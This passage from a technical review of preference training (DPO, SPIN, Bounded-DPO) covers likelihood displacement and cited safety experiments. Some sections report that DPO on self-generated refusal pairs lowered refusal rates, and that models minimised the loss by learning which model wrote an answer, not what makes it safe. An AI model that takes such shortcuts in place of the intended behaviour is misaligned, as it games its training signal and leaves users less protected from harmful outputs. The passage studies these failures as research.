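A policy generates its most probable answers most often. In the example, it generates A 70% of the time, and lowering A's probability spreads the difference over the other three answers.

A single self-generated negative can still concentrate the distribution. If the policy writes B, pushing B down raises A to 88%. But these effects cancel out over many samples. A's score falls by 0.3 in the 70% of cases where the policy writes A and rises by 0.7 in the other 30%, so its average change is zero, as it is for every other answer. When the negatives come from an outside model that usually writes D, the changes don't cancel out, and nearly every step moves the policy further towards A.

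The cancellation that makes fresh self-generated negatives add little to SFT should therefore also limit the damage they do. However, Ren and Sutherland's main experiments use off-policy pairs, so they don't measure this predicted advantage of using the policy's own answers.

The protection also weakens as the rejected answers get older. Suppose training keeps rejecting A without drawing new samples. After four steps, A is down to 8%, B has risen to 78%, and C has begun to lose probability too. A started as the most probable answer, but training is still pushing it down now that it is improbable. SPIN makes two passes over each batch of rejected answers, so it could have this problem within an iteration. DPO reduces its weight on a pair as the gap between the implicit rewards grows. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which extends the analysis to models that also process images,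 argues that this reduction is often too small for rejected answers that are already easy to tell apart from the chosen ones.

The four-answer example leaves out the chosen answer. If the same step pushes B up as strongly as it pushes D down, the changes to A's and C's scores cancel. B then rises to 41% and A falls to 52%, so there is no squeezing. In a real model, though, the two pushes apply to the same choice only up to the first token where the answers differ. After that, each token of the rejected answer follows different text from the chosen answer's tokens, and only the downward push acts directly on it. Ren and Sutherland argue that the squeezing effect still dominates when the preceding text differs enough.

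### When the chosen answer loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem they call likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls as intended but the chosen answers become less probable. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers.

When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but other spellings of "yes" took its place. They call the first outcome catastrophic and the second benign.

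A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by comparing this list with the token's own list. Training on a preference pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

An invented example with two numbers per token shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Let "No" be (1, 0.5), "Never" (1.5, −0.5) and "Yes" (−1, 0.5), where the first number represents negative meaning. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1). If the embedding moves by that amount, the score of "No" doesn't change, "Never" loses 1.25 and "Yes" gains 1. If "Never" was already improbable, "No" loses probability to "Yes". Both words in the pair express refusal, so subtracting one from the other leaves nothing that favors refusal.

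Training also adjusts each token's own vector, and this adjustment favors the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stayed fixed, the chosen token could not lose probability in this setting. A softmax example with fixed inputs therefore can't reproduce this drop in probability.

For longer answers, let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer. With a single pair, the chosen answer loses probability whenever

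$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle > \|g_w\|^2$$

This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's is larger. Razin and colleagues estimate the risk with a score of the same form, which they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). It replaces each gradient with H, the sum of the hidden embeddings over an answer:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

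They ranked pairs from two public datasets by this score and trained three models on small groups of them. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, while in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict these changes.

Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, but both models ended up refusing fewer. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labeled refusals as better. Over 70% of the resulting pairs contained two refusals, so DPO often lowered the probability of one refusal while favoring another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented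 the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

### What happens as the policy approaches the target

In SPIN, the rejected answers should come to resemble the targets as training succeeds. If H_l starts out orthogonal to H_w, CHES starts at −‖H_w‖², which favors the target. The score rises to zero as H_l approaches H_w. If H_l has the same direction as H_w but is 20% larger, perhaps because the rejected answer is longer, the score is +0.2‖H_w‖² and the target is likely to lose probability.

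The theory therefore predicts more displacement in later iterations, with the greatest risk from responses that closely resemble the target but are longer. It also suggests that the model might lose good qualities that both answers share. If both are accurate and well organized, training on the pair does not reinforce those qualities and may mainly teach the model a minor difference in wording.

The available measurements of SPIN only partly fit the prediction. In the SPACE trial, the targets' rewards fell in SPIN's first iteration, when the target and the model's own answer should have been least alike, so similarity can't be the whole cause. A more direct test would track CHES scores and target probabilities over several iterations. It would also have to track which answers gained probability, because displacement does no harm if it favors answers as good as the target.

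### Limiting the push on rejected answers

The DPO loss leaves more room to lower the rejected answer than to raise the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. Raising the chosen answer to 100% widens the gap between the log-probabilities by 0.9. Lowering the rejected answer to 0.1% widens it by 4.6, and the rejected answer's log-probability can keep falling without limit. The loss can therefore approach its minimum with the chosen answer at almost any probability.

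Cho and colleagues also argue that the gradient grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. That is true of the gradient with respect to the probability itself, but a model's parameters affect the probability through the softmax scores, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score never exceeds 1. The extra room for the probability to fall is therefore the more convincing explanation.

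Their remedy, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l|x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l|x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$$

They recommend λ = 0.5. In the example, the mixture can then fall only from 10% to 5%, which widens the gap by at most 0.7. Any further improvement has to come from raising the chosen answer's probability. They prove that, for a single pair, the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss never rises during training.

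The mixture also weakens the downward push on the rejected answer as training proceeds. This push starts half as strong as the upward push on the chosen answer, and falls to 9% as strong once the rejected answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value. The probability of an answer hundreds of tokens long can easily drop that far. After that, training mostly raises the probability of the chosen answer, as SFT does.

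Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval.

| Training | 0.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.0 | not reported |
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 |

On GSM8K, with different training data, the small model scored 27.5% after DPO and 30.0% after Bounded-DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each setup only once, so differences of one or two points could be noise. Their pairs came from existing datasets. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also reports that penalizing rejected answers less strongly markedly reduces the squeezing effect.

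### Good general scores, poor safety

The most worrying result for pairs with a fixed good answer and a self-generated negative comes from safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind SPACE, tested six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on each model with 50,000 general and 50,000 safety-related examples, then ran DPO with 10,000 pairs, varying the source of the answers.

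In three of the datasets, every rejected answer came from the model being trained, and no judge compared it with the chosen answer. The chosen answers came from the original dataset, GPT-4o or a larger open model. In another dataset, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.

With general prompts, changing the source of the responses moved each model's average score across five benchmarks of knowledge and common sense by no more than two points. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more. Every model scored 4 to 11 points higher on TruthfulQA when trained with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones than when trained only on its own answers, while Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 6 points lower on MMLU.

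With safety prompts, the results diverged sharply. The table gives attack success rates (lower is better), the percentage of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the model's response the highest harmfulness rating.

| Model | Dataset's answer chosen, own rejected | GPT-4o's chosen, own rejected | Larger model's chosen, own rejected | Best and worst of 11 models | Dataset's human-labeled pairs | Best and worst of its own |
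|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51 | 53 | 47 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 56 | 50 | 30 | 27 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 31 | 30 | 33 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 56 | 52 | 62 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69 | 66 | 69 | 30 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 66 | 68 | 39 | 41 | 29 |

Attack success averaged 54% when the chosen answers came from GPT-4o and 14% when both the chosen and rejected answers came from the policy. A cruder measure, which checks for typical refusal phrases, gave a smaller gap of 77% to 54%. Wang and colleagues found the same overall pattern with prompts from a second safety dataset. Their full table has no scores from before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or failed to make them safer.

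Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, but they used a judge for the single-model pairs and not for the pairs with GPT-4o. The average was 22% when a reward model picked from the answers of all 11 models, and 26% with the original human labels. Most of the improvement over the unjudged pairs therefore appears even when other models supply many of the answers. Using only the policy's own answers lowers the average by another 8 points.

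Unjudged pairs can also directly train the model to behave wrongly. If the policy and GPT-4o both refuse a harmful request, the rule still rejects the policy's refusal. Razin and colleagues found that this can do considerable damage. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model labels the GPT-4o pairs. That would separate the effect of the judge from that of the source, but their full table doesn't include this version.

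Self-generated pairs worked best in the safety study by Wang and colleagues but badly in the one by Razin and colleagues, probably because the two answers in each of Razin's pairs often differed too little. Razin and colleagues started with models that usually refused, and they took only two answers per request, so both were often refusals. Taking the best and worst of several answers is more likely to produce a pair that differs in safety.

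### Learning who wrote the answer

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the policy can lower the loss by learning to tell the two models' answers apart, without learning what makes an answer safe.

Suppose GPT-4o's answers are safe 95% of the time and the policy's 70% of the time. By the formula Curci and colleagues used for formatting, safety alone would identify the chosen answer in 62.5% of pairs, while signs of which model wrote each answer could identify it in almost all of them. If the policy wrote both answers, those signs would give no information, and training would have to use some other difference.

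Two measurements support this account. Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected answers. When GPT-4o wrote one set and the policy wrote the other, the classifier's scores for the two sets hardly overlapped. They overlapped much more when the policy wrote both. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while the loss on the policy's own pairs fell slowly.

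A model can change substantially in reaching a low loss. With β = 0.1, reducing the loss on a pair to 0.01 requires a shift of 46 in the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO's weight on the pair is then only 1% of its maximum, so further training on it teaches the model little about safety.

Ren and Sutherland found a further sign that models are sensitive to authorship. SFT on one answer written by ChatGPT also raised the probability of other ChatGPT answers, even those with very different meanings. They suggest that the shared phrasing acts as a fingerprint.

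Across all the models and datasets, Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack success when the classifier could separate the chosen and rejected answers moderately well. Making the answers as similar as possible doesn't solve the problem, probably because pairs that the classifier can barely separate contain too little information about safety.

They also tried to remove obvious cues from the pairs that used the dataset's chosen answers. Attack success was 51% originally, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs with equally relevant answers. None of these three cues alone explains the failure. The policy may be using subtler signs of authorship, but wrong labels could also produce this result, since most of the wrong labels would remain after these changes.

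### Style gains in chat benchmarks

The same shortcut could raise scores on chat benchmarks, where style directly affects the result. A policy that learned only to sound more like its teacher might win more comparisons without becoming more accurate, especially when a GPT-4 model is both teacher and judge, as in the DNO studies.

Some earlier results look like this. In the original DNO study, SPIN's rule raised the student's chat win rate but lowered its math accuracy. In the original SPIN trial, the model's answer about Horsham copied the target's disclaimer without the caution behind it.

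Style can't account for all of SPIN's gains, because GSM8K scores rose in the original trial and a correct final number doesn't depend on tone. Refreshing the rejected answers should also make authorship a weaker cue in SPIN. Wang and colleagues instead trained for three passes on one fixed set of pairs, which gave the model more time to learn the authorship shortcut.

A direct test would have the policy rewrite the teacher's answers in its own style before using them as the chosen ones. If the chat gains shrank while the content stayed the same, style would explain the difference. The nine-model experiment by Curci and colleagues made authorship a less reliable cue, and most students gained slightly more, but its benchmarks didn't measure chat style.
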